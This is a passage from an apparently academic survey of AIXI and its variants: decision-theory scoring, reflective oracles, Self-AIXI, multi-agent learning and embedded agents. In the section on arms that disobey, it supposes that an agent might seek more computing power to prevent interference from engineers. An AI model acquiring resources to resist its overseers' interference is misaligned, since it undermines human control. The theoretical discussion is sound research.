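AIXI's incomputability has some connection with its ability to learn, because the proof in *On the Computability of AIXI* depends on AIXI's predictions becoming accurate. But any agent we could run is computable, so it would lack AIXI's protection however well it learned.

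Philosophers had already discussed a similar imbalance between predictor and agent. Michael Scriven argued that people are unpredictable because someone who wants to foil a prediction can repeat the predictor's reasoning and do the opposite. In a 1966 reply, David Lewis and Jane Richardson questioned Scriven's assumption that both sides would have time to finish their reasoning, according to an abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*. In Hutter's setup, AIXI always finishes its calculation, and no environment in its class can reproduce all its choices.

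### Assigning one theory to a whole population

Claims that one decision theory beats another often rest on an informal standard. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, defines a correct result as one that maximises expected utility, but says that intuition plays a part in judging this. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes an explicit measure. He imagines a policy-maker who can use education or regulation to make everyone in a population follow the same theory *d*. The score of the theory is the average utility that would result:

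$$E(U(d))$$

Here $U(d)$ is the utility that a randomly chosen member of the population would have if everyone followed *d*.

This measure corrects for the kind of luck in Wells's blue-eyes example. Making everyone two-box would not change anyone's eye colour, so the same people would find \$1 million in the opaque box, and everyone would have \$1,000 more than if they all one-boxed.

Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as high as EDT if agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider, and if a theory affects utility only through the actions it recommends.

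Under the same assumptions, no theory scores higher than Sjölander's own "personal decision theory". CDT, as he defines it, recommends the action with the best average effect on the population, while personal decision theory recommends the action that is best for the individual. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%, followers of CDT would all smoke, whereas followers of personal decision theory would smoke only if it benefited them. But for personal decision theory, the first assumption requires each person to know exactly how every action would affect them. Its followers win partly because they have more information, as does AIμ, the agent that knows its environment.

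In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption can fail, because a predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. With the usual amounts of money, the score is

$$E(U(d))=1{,}000\,P(\text{two-box})+1{,}000{,}000\,\bigl(1-P(\text{forecast two-box})\bigr)$$

where both probabilities are those that would hold if everyone followed *d*. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker assigns CDT instead of EDT. Everyone who switches to CDT gains \$1,000 from the transparent box but loses Δ × \$1,000,000 on average from the opaque one. CDT therefore scores higher when Δ is below 0.001, and EDT scores higher when it is above.

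Suppose the predictor reads people's thoughts and forecasts two-boxing for 99% of CDT followers and 1% of EDT followers. Δ is 0.98, and the scores are \$11,000 for CDT and \$990,000 for EDT. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, teaching people a different theory doesn't change the forecasts, so Δ is 0. If half the population gets a full box, CDT scores \$501,000 and EDT scores \$500,000.

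The second case may seem odd, because EDT agents one-box even though their choice has no connection with the forecast once everyone follows the same theory. They one-box because they rely on the correlation between forecasts and choices from before the policy-maker intervened, when Sjölander assumes the two matched well enough. The intervention breaks that correlation.

His result also requires that any two theories that recommend the same action lead to the same forecasts, and that agents do not randomise. A theory that randomises can sometimes beat both CDT and EDT. For example, if a predictor forecast two-boxing only for agents that were more likely than not to two-box, an agent that two-boxed 49% of the time would always get the million and would average \$1,000,490.

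Skalse's game does not contradict Sjölander's theorem about CDT. In the version built against CDT, Carl cannot have correct beliefs about the closed box, so the theorem's first assumption does not hold.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion, Sjölander's measure does not exclude any problem as unfair. A mind reader who paid all followers of EDT would raise EDT's score, because the measure includes everything a theory brings about, even if the agent's actions play no part. The measure is therefore a good guide to which theory a policy-maker should promote. But a causal theorist could accept that schools should teach one-boxing when the predictor can detect the lesson, and still insist that a person standing in front of the boxes should take both.

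Sjölander's model covers a single choice between two actions, made by agents who do not affect one another. He leaves repeated decisions and interactions between agents to future research, so the measure cannot yet score AIXI over a lifetime of actions.

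## AIXI against another AIXI

Sjölander's measure leaves out decisions in which agents affect one another. A simple example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices are the same, and the other, the spoiler, wins if they differ. The table gives the matcher's reward, then the spoiler's.

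| | Spoiler plays heads | Spoiler plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the earlier comparisons, each agent faced an environment on its own. Here, each player's environment consists of the rules and the other player, so the two players never face the same problem by Skalse's physical standard, even if both are AIXI.

### Why AIXI cannot represent its opponent

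The rewards in matching pennies reveal the other player's coin. A program that computed the matcher's environment would therefore also compute the spoiler's choices. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no program can compute AIXI's choices, so no such program exists if the spoiler is AIXI. If both players are AIXI, each player's true environment is therefore outside its hypothesis class.

AIXI's guarantees depend on its prior giving the true environment positive weight. Without that weight, the proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate along its own history no longer applies. AIXI might still predict well, but the two players in this game cannot both do so.

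Suppose both players have learned the rules and care only about the current round. Each predicts the other's coin and chooses the side it considers more likely to win. In every round, the loser must have given the other player's actual coin a probability of at most 1/2, or it would have chosen differently. That adds at least 1/4 to the loser's total squared error. After 1,000 rounds, the two players' total squared errors add up to at least 250, and the sum keeps growing as long as the game lasts.

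Solomonoff's theorem limits the total prediction error to a finite amount on any sequence that a program can generate. The two agents' play therefore never settles into a pattern that a program could produce, because both agents would learn it and both would then have to win, which is impossible.

### The grain of truth

Game theorists studied this problem before anyone applied it to AIXI. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game infinitely often and see each other's moves. They proved that if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin.

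This condition is a grain of truth, like the one in Kim and Lee's proof about AIQI. It is easy to meet if we tell the players each other's strategies, but then they have nothing to learn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that includes the best plan for playing against its own members. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always scores higher in the current round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Against such opponents, the best plan is to cooperate until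 the other player seems likely to defect soon, then defect first. The opponent will never cooperate after that, so the best plan is to keep defecting, which makes the plan itself a strategy in the class.

Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this arrangement. The best response may now be to cooperate again after a defection, in case the opponent forgives, but no strategy in the class does that. Adding this response to the class changes what players should believe and may create another best response outside the class.

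Matching pennies shows why larger classes have the same difficulty. A player that learned to predict every strategy in the class could always choose the winning side and would eventually beat them all. If the class also contained an equally good predictor in the opposite role, each would have to beat the other, which is impossible. AIXI's class has this problem because it contains every computable strategy, but the best response to a universal prior over those strategies is not computable.

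### A box that claims to solve the halting problem

Besides an opponent, AIXI cannot represent a device that solves the halting problem. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who sell black boxes that can tell whether any program will eventually halt. The sample box passes every test scientists can devise. But an AI with a universal prior, assigned to protect Earth from fraud, forbids the sale because it gives zero probability to the existence of such a box and so attributes every correct answer to luck.

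Suppose a person gives the aliens' claim a probability of one in a million. If the claim is false, the person expects the box to guess, with an even chance of being right each time. After 20 correct answers, the person thinks the claim is about as likely to be true as false. After 40, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. AIXI's probability for the same claim starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it.

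However, AIXI can learn to predict the box's answers. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits. Someone who knew exactly how many of them halt could run them all at once, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. This number fits in 31 bits, so a program containing it and a short search routine can match the box's answers to all two billion questions, which would take about 245,000 years to ask. Each correct answer doubles this program's odds against a program that guesses, so it overtakes the guessing program after about as many answers as the number of bits by which it is longer.

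In the discussion of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a reply to the box argument argues more generally that a universal predictor cannot do much worse than a person, whatever is inside the box. It adds that a person might still win more money betting on the box, depending on the rules. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asks how well anyone could test such a box. No finite number of answers could distinguish it from a program with a long enough list of them.

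Dai's story therefore shows that a person can consider an idea that none of AIXI's hypotheses express, but not that the person would predict better or earn more reward. A person who trusts the box cannot calculate its answers either, and if a program could imitate the person's predictions, AIXI's hypothesis class already includes those predictions. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether an AI that approximates universal prediction might do as well as any other agent we could build, even without the right beliefs.

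Dai considers giving the AI a prior based on a more powerful kind of computer, but the AI would then give zero probability to even more powerful boxes. A different kind of extension works for games between equals.

### How a reflective oracle answers questions

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that Kim and Lee use for AIQI, in 2015. The programs that consult such an oracle can toss coins, and it answers questions about those same programs. Each question names a program *T*, an input and a number *p*, and asks whether *T* prints 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The rules for the answer are

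$$P(T\text{ prints }1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes}\qquad\qquad P(T\text{ prints }0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

The oracle avoids contradiction because it can answer at random. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, and if it always answers no, the program always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. The oracle's answer is fixed only when the probability is above or below 1/2, so it is allowed to answer at random here. No other probability of answering yes would be consistent.

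The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every *p* below 0.3 and no for every *p* above 0.5, but it can switch from yes to no anywhere between the two. If it switches at 0.4, it treats the program as printing 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

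A program can find the switching point by testing 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten tests narrow it down to within a thousandth.

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure assigns provisional answers to the first few questions, checks them by running the programs for a limited time, then adds more questions and more time. If it finds a contradiction, it changes an earlier answer. Every answer eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when.

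This oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to work out the oracle's answer about the program itself, without asking for that answer directly, and then do the opposite. An agent whose hypotheses rely on this oracle therefore still could not represent Dai's box.

### A class that contains its own best agents

Reflective oracles make it possible to build a hypothesis class that includes environments with equally powerful agents in them. The construction has four steps:

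1. List every program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each describes a complete environment, because the oracle fills in the missing probability of programs that may run forever.
2. Give each environment a weight and combine them into a mixture, as AIXI does. A program with the oracle can generate the mixture's percepts, so the mixture also belongs to the class.
3. Estimate the value of each action under the mixture. With discounting, distant rewards hardly matter, so looking far enough ahead gives any precision required.
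4. Use the oracle to choose between the actions.

The last step is necessary because estimates alone cannot settle a tie, as with the two levers whose estimated values kept changing places. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and write a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1\bigr)$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent plays heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but then both actions are equally good.

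The resulting agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, so the class includes any environment made up of a computable game and other such agents. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor described this kind of agent in 2015, and researchers call it reflective AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A program can approximate its choices by making better and better guesses, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI. But they consider reflective AIXI's unlimited use of computation a serious limitation.

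### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

Suppose the matcher and the spoiler know each other's programs and consult the same reflective oracle. The matcher plays heads if the spoiler is more likely to play heads, and the spoiler plays tails if the matcher is more likely to play heads.

If the spoiler played heads with probability above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads. The spoiler would then always play tails, which contradicts the assumption. If the spoiler played heads with probability below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails and the spoiler would always play heads, again a contradiction. So the spoiler must play heads exactly half the time, and by the same reasoning, so must the matcher.

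Each player wins half the rounds on average, and neither could do better by changing strategy. Each finds heads and tails equally good and follows the oracle's random answer rather than deliberately choosing at random.

This depends on both players using the same oracle. Two drivers approaching each other on a road with no rules will each keep to the side they expect the other to keep to. One reflective oracle could answer as though everyone keeps left, and another as though everyone keeps right. Both oracles are consistent, but two drivers who consult different ones will crash.

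In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that giving all players the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Learning to play an unknown opponent

Players who don't know each other's programs have to learn from the game. Wyeth and colleagues prove that they can do so if the game is computable, repeats forever, and lets the players see each other's moves. Each player must also know its own payoffs and hold beliefs that give positive weight to every strategy that a program with the oracle can follow. The players then satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, and their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no one could gain more than a small margin ε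 by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds eventually play each side about half the time.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues suggested without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply, but thought every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof and show that players don't need this knowledge.

Their result seems to conflict with work by the economist John Nachbar, who proved that no class of strategies can have a certain set of attractive properties together. One property is that for any strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising strategy is reasonably likely to take. The oracle's class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round *t*, uses the oracle to find what the *t*th program would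 do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

If the players don't know the game, reflective AIXI can fail even though its hypothesis class contains the truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the spoiler always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds out of three but could win every round by always playing heads. The spoiler could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads. Both have dogmatic priors that make them expect to lose forever if they change strategy, so neither does, and they never approach an equilibrium.

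For unknown games, Leike and colleagues replace the Bayesian agents with Thompson sampling agents, which explore more because of their random draws. They prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time, for any margin ε. The result holds for any computable game, and the players' strategies are limit computable. The players don't need to know how many opponents they have, or whether they have any.

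A best response here is the best reply to how the other players behave in the situations that arise. Players may still respond badly to situations they have never seen. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike notes that two Thompson sampling agents need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

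### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI is uncertain about other players but still plans its own future actions by choosing the best one at each step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its future actions instead. It has a mixture ξ of possible environments, as AIXI does, and another mixture ζ of policies that it might itself be following. Its action after a history *h* is

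$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The value on the right is the reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

With two pulls of the levers from the first section, Self-AIXI may make a different first choice from AIXI. The left lever pays 5, and the right lever pays 12 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. AIXI pulls the right lever first because it knows that it will choose well on the second pull. Self-AIXI may pull the left lever first if it thinks it is equally likely to pull either lever the second time, whatever happens first.

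| First pull | AIXI expects | Self-AIXI expects |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 9.5 |
| Right | 11.3 | 8.5 |

Self-AIXI therefore begins with the left lever. But on the second pull it has no later pull to predict, so it picks the lever with the higher expected reward. If it plays many such games, it will learn that it chooses well on the second pull. Its expectations for the first pull will then match AIXI's, and it will begin with the right lever. In longer tasks, the improvement can spread in the same way from later decisions to earlier ones.

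Catt and colleagues prove that the difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero on average, along the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Self-AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure, calculated from the current history onwards, therefore approaches the maximum. They also compared small computable versions of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

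One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. This is the grain of truth problem again, now for a single agent. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. They also correct the formula for the agent's expected reward to account for what the latest action reveals about the agent's policy.

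The other assumption is that, on average, the agent's shortfall would not be much larger after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can be at most about 1% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this assumption except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues find it slightly unnatural and note that nobody has proved it for any combination of policies and environments.

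### Cooperation between similar agents

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, drops this independence. Its agents consider universes instead of environments. A universe is a hypothesis that predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts, so an agent's own action can be evidence about how others will act.

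This matters most when the players are alike. Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each copy considers it equally likely that both will cooperate and that both will defect.

An agent that evaluates actions as AIXI does assigns a 50% chance to the other copy cooperating, whatever it does. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that considers universes treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. If it cooperates, it must be in the universe where both cooperate, so it expects 3. If it defects, it expects 1, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory applied to a game, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends it as the rational way for such agents to choose.

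AIXI could also cooperate if it gave enough weight to an environment in which the other player copies its action, like the machine that fills the box in Newcomb's problem. But AIXI's action does not make that environment more likely.

With these rewards, cooperating has the higher expected reward only if the agent thinks the other player is more than about 71% likely to make the same choice. According to the paper, there is reason to expect some similarity between the players, because similar agents are simpler to describe together. A 1,000-bit program that runs twice takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

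The universal prior therefore gives any particular pair of unrelated agents far less weight than a pair of copies. But there are about $2^{1000}$ possible second programs, so the combined weight of the unrelated pairs may be about the same as that of the copies. The paper proves that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This does not guarantee the 71% needed here, so the agent may also need experience with the other player to reach it.

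The paper also defines two alternatives to Nash equilibrium that allow for such links between players. In an embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best choice given how similar the players really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be the best choice given how similar that player believes they are.

The convergence theorem shows that the agents' play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth, which the paper again secures with reflective oracles. Such an equilibrium can rest on beliefs that the agents never test. For example, an agent might cooperate in every round because it believes that if it defected, the other player would too, and it never finds out whether this is true because it never defects.

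### Whether these agents are still AIXI

The agents in this section change different parts of AIXI's definition.

| Agent | What its hypotheses predict | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, using ordinary programs | Plans the best action at every future step |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, using programs with a reflective oracle | Plans as AIXI does, and lets the oracle break ties |
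| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, separately | Picks the best next action, given the later actions it predicts |
| Agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Percepts and its own actions, together | Treats its own action as evidence about the universe |

Reflective AIXI most deserves to be called AIXI, because it keeps AIXI's way of choosing and changes only the hypotheses and the treatment of ties. Self-AIXI replaces AIXI's planning, but if its assumptions hold, it gets about as much reward as AIXI would. The agents that consider universes follow a different decision theory, so their cooperation is not evidence that AIXI would cooperate. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a simpler variant, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict actions and percepts together.

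The Thompson sampling agents are further from AIXI than reflective AIXI is, even when they use the same hypotheses. They sometimes act as if an environment they consider unlikely were the true one, so they don't maximise expected reward. In unknown games, they have a convergence guarantee, while reflective AIXI, which does maximise expected reward, can keep losing rounds it could have won.

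## Agents stored inside the world they act in

The agents in the previous section can reason about other agents, but their own computation still takes place outside the world they act on. A machine running an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that an accident could break. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. According to *Anvil Problem*, this is because neither AIXI nor AIXI*tl* can represent an outside event changing how it computes.

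### The anvil

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per cycle and has 100 cycles left. It assigns a 2% chance that dropping an anvil on its head would raise its reward to 2 in every later cycle. Otherwise, it expects to lose only the reward from the cycle it spends on the experiment. Its expected reward from the experiment is 0.02 × 198 + 0.98 × 99, or about 101, which is more than the 100 it would earn otherwise, so it drops the anvil. If it had also assigned a 10% chance that the anvil would end all reward, it would have expected only about 91 and left the anvil alone.

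AIXI can consider an environment in which all reward stops after the anvil falls, but it may have little reason to give that environment much weight. A person who knows that brains do the thinking can infer the danger from what anvils do to other objects. AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside, so none of them can represent those actions as the output of a computer in the robot's head. The program for the dangerous environment may therefore need a special rule that stops reward when the anvil falls. If that rule adds 10 bits, the environment gets about a thousandth of the weight of the simpler one without the rule, and the robot still drops the anvil.

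The difficulty remains even if the agent is made small enough to run. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a predictor that allows only environments whose programs have length at most *l* and take at most *t* steps per turn. Running all these programs takes the predictor far more than *t* steps per turn, and any world that contains it must perform those steps too. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. Soares mentions AIXI*tl* as an example, although AIXI*tl* limits the candidate programs for the agent, not the environments.

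*The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's remedy, which is to have a person watch the machine and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This could teach the machine to leave anvils alone, but it would still be confident that damage to its body cannot corrupt its memories, so it might still erase its own hard drive.

Defenders of AIXI point out that people who believed in immaterial souls managed to stay alive. But those people also felt pain, which works like Hutter's button because it usually punishes a mistake before the damage is fatal. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly.

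### Learning from an arm that disobeys

A more ambitious reply changes how AIXI treats its own past actions. Suppose an engineer's electrode moves the robot's arm, so that the history contains an action AIXI would not have chosen. The usual version of AIXI does not treat this action as evidence about how the world works, so it learns nothing about its hardware from the fact that the action occurred.

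The modified agent ignores its record of past actions and instead fills its history with the actions it would have chosen in each earlier cycle, given what it had observed. It also watches its arm through a camera. If the arm does something the agent did not choose, a program can describe the mismatch as a fact about the environment.

Suppose pressing a green button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a red button gives 0. Engineers hold a magnet near the robot's processor, which makes the arm press a button at random. The agent chooses green every time but sees the arm press red in half the cycles, so it learns that magnets reduce its reward by an average of 0.5 per cycle. After experiencing several kinds of mild interference, it can infer that an anvil dropped on the processor would permanently end its control over the arm.

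A theorem supports this reply. Let *f* be any computable rule by which the world alters the agent's actions. The modified agent, with its actions altered by *f*, earns as much in environment μ as ordinary AIXI would earn in an environment $\mu_f$ that receives the unaltered actions and applies *f* itself:

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{mod}}}_{\mu}=V^{\text{AIXI}}_{\mu_f}$$

If μ is computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains it. The agent still cannot represent damage to how it chooses, but it can represent a world where its choices are no longer carried out, which is often just as good for planning.

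The agent needs to experience mild interference first, because if it meets an anvil before a magnet, it has no evidence to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly and can recalculate its past choices exactly. A real machine could only approximate those choices, and its approximations would improve with more computing power. It might then mistake its earlier, cruder choices for interference and seek more computing power to prevent further interference, though there is no proof that it would.

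The reply covers only the agent's control over its body. It gives the agent no new commands, so it would not help AIXI*tl* in the Precommitment game, where Omega inspects the contents of memory.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mixture already contains something that resembles death. Some of its programs stop printing percepts, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If the only two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing probability is 0.1.

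Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), interpret this gap as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. They prove that ending the interaction is equivalent, for an agent that maximises value, to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

Whether such an agent avoids death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, living is never worse than dying. If they run from −1 to 0, the informed agent AIμ will seek death, because death is worth 0 and no reward in life can be higher. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the behavior of an agent that lived forever, since every policy would lose the same amount.

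Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A program that stops printing percepts may describe a world that ends, or it may just make no further predictions. In the second case, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

They illustrate death with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the environment ends before paying. The reward in cycle *t* has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth

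$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\times2^{-t}\times2^{-t}=\tfrac23$$

where one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the weight and the other is the chance of surviving that long. An agent that treats the gap as death therefore prefers always choosing action 1.

An agent that treats the gap as ignorance can consider every way of filling it and assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter express this with a tool called the Choquet integral:

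$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

Here *u* is the utility of a history, and Core(ν) is the set of ordinary probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as ν does. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, so both interpretations give the same value.

In the perilous environment, however, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 in every cycle. Always choosing action 2 guarantees a total of 1 and adds 1/3 on average from the cycles where the reward is 2, so it is worth 4/3, and the agent now prefers it.

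With rewards between −1 and 0, the change is in the opposite direction. An agent that treats the gap as death favors it, while one that assumes the worst expects −1 forever and avoids it. Two agents with the same prior and environment can therefore prefer different actions because they assign different values to a history that stops.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Neither interpretation connects the missing probability to the agent's hardware. AIXI would avoid the anvil for this reason only if it gave enough weight to programs in which its percepts pass through the robot's computer and stop when the computer breaks.

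### Writing the agent into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) put the agent inside the environment from the start instead of repairing AIXI. They begin with the Legg–Hutter measure and Russell's bounded optimality, then remove the boundary between agent and world in stages.

In the first version, the agent is a program with limited memory and a limited number of computing steps per cycle. In each cycle it outputs an action and the program it will run next, so it can modify itself. In the next version, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment decides what that program will be. The environment can therefore change the agent's code and memory, but a separate device with unlimited power still runs the code. In the final version, the environment also runs the code, without a separate device.

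A contestant is now a string of bits that a designer writes into part of the world. The best one is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial string, which can have at most *l* bits, and $\pi_t$ is what that part of the world contains at time *t*. The length limit applies only at the start, because the world may allow the string to grow. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each possible content at the next step. The utility function *u* gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1.

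The formula has no actions, percepts or time limit. If a calculation takes too long, the world keeps changing while it runs, and the score reflects those changes.

Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart.

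Suppose only the first 100 steps count, with equal weight. A passive string has a 50% chance of losing its heart to a glider after 40 steps, and otherwise survives. Its score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70. Another string builds a wall that stops every glider, but building it has a 20% chance of destroying the heart after 10 steps. Its score is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82, the higher of the two. Danger from a string's own activity affects its score in the same way as danger from gliders.

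Under this formula, all agents start in the same place, with the same ρ and the same utility function, and differ only in their initial bits. In the Precommitment game, it was unclear whether a robot's registers belonged to the agent or to the environment. That distinction makes no difference here, because the registers are part of the world that the formula scores. Heat from the processor is also included if ρ describes its effects.

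AIXI cannot be included in this comparison because no finite string of bits in a computable world can compute its actions. A designer could include AIXI*tl* if *l* were large enough, but the world would keep changing while AIXI*tl* checked its proofs. Orseau and Ring add that, as currently defined, neither agent can predict or control the effects of its actions on the machine that runs it.

Still, no agent is best in every environment. Orseau and Ring note that, at the stage where the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The best string is therefore best only on average, under a particular ρ.

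### Does this assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter agree that the most extreme version seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. AIXI's equation describes how to choose an action after any history, by predicting and planning. Orseau and Ring's formula ranks finished strings without describing how a good one works. The highest-ranked string might learn and plan, or it might do neither, as with a thick wall around a heart.

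Soares makes the related objection that the designer has to supply ρ, a distribution that already describes their beliefs about the world, so the formula explains little about how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we have very little insight into ρ, which stands for the universe we live in.

Comparing two given strings requires fewer assumptions than explaining why one of them is good, so the formula can still serve as a scoring rule. But a scoring rule also needs a set of worlds, and Soares explains why that set is hard to choose for embedded agents. Almost no computable world contains a given program, so scoring the program in all of them would be strange. Restricting the test to worlds that do contain it requires defining what it means for a world to contain a program, and nobody has a satisfactory definition. Orseau and Ring avoid this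 problem by writing each string into a fixed place at the start. After that, the agent's boundary may blur or disappear, and the utility function still assigns a score based on whatever part of the world it covers.

The formula also leaves open how an agent should reason about itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement from Soares's institute, describes work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive design lets an agent put off an important task forever because it can always rely on a later version to do it. Orseau and Ring's formula would give such an agent a low score if the task mattered, but it does not show how to correct the reasoning.

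### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

Wyeth and Hutter propose a smaller change that keeps AIXI's equation mostly intact. AIXI predicts percepts and treats its own actions as given. Joint AIXI, their variant, uses a universal distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same rules produced both. It predicts the next percept after a history *h* and an action $a_t$ as

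$$\sum_i w_i(h,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

The corresponding weights in AIXI depend only on *h*. In joint AIXI they also depend on $a_t$, because each hypothesis $\nu_i$ predicts actions as well and gains weight when it predicts them correctly.

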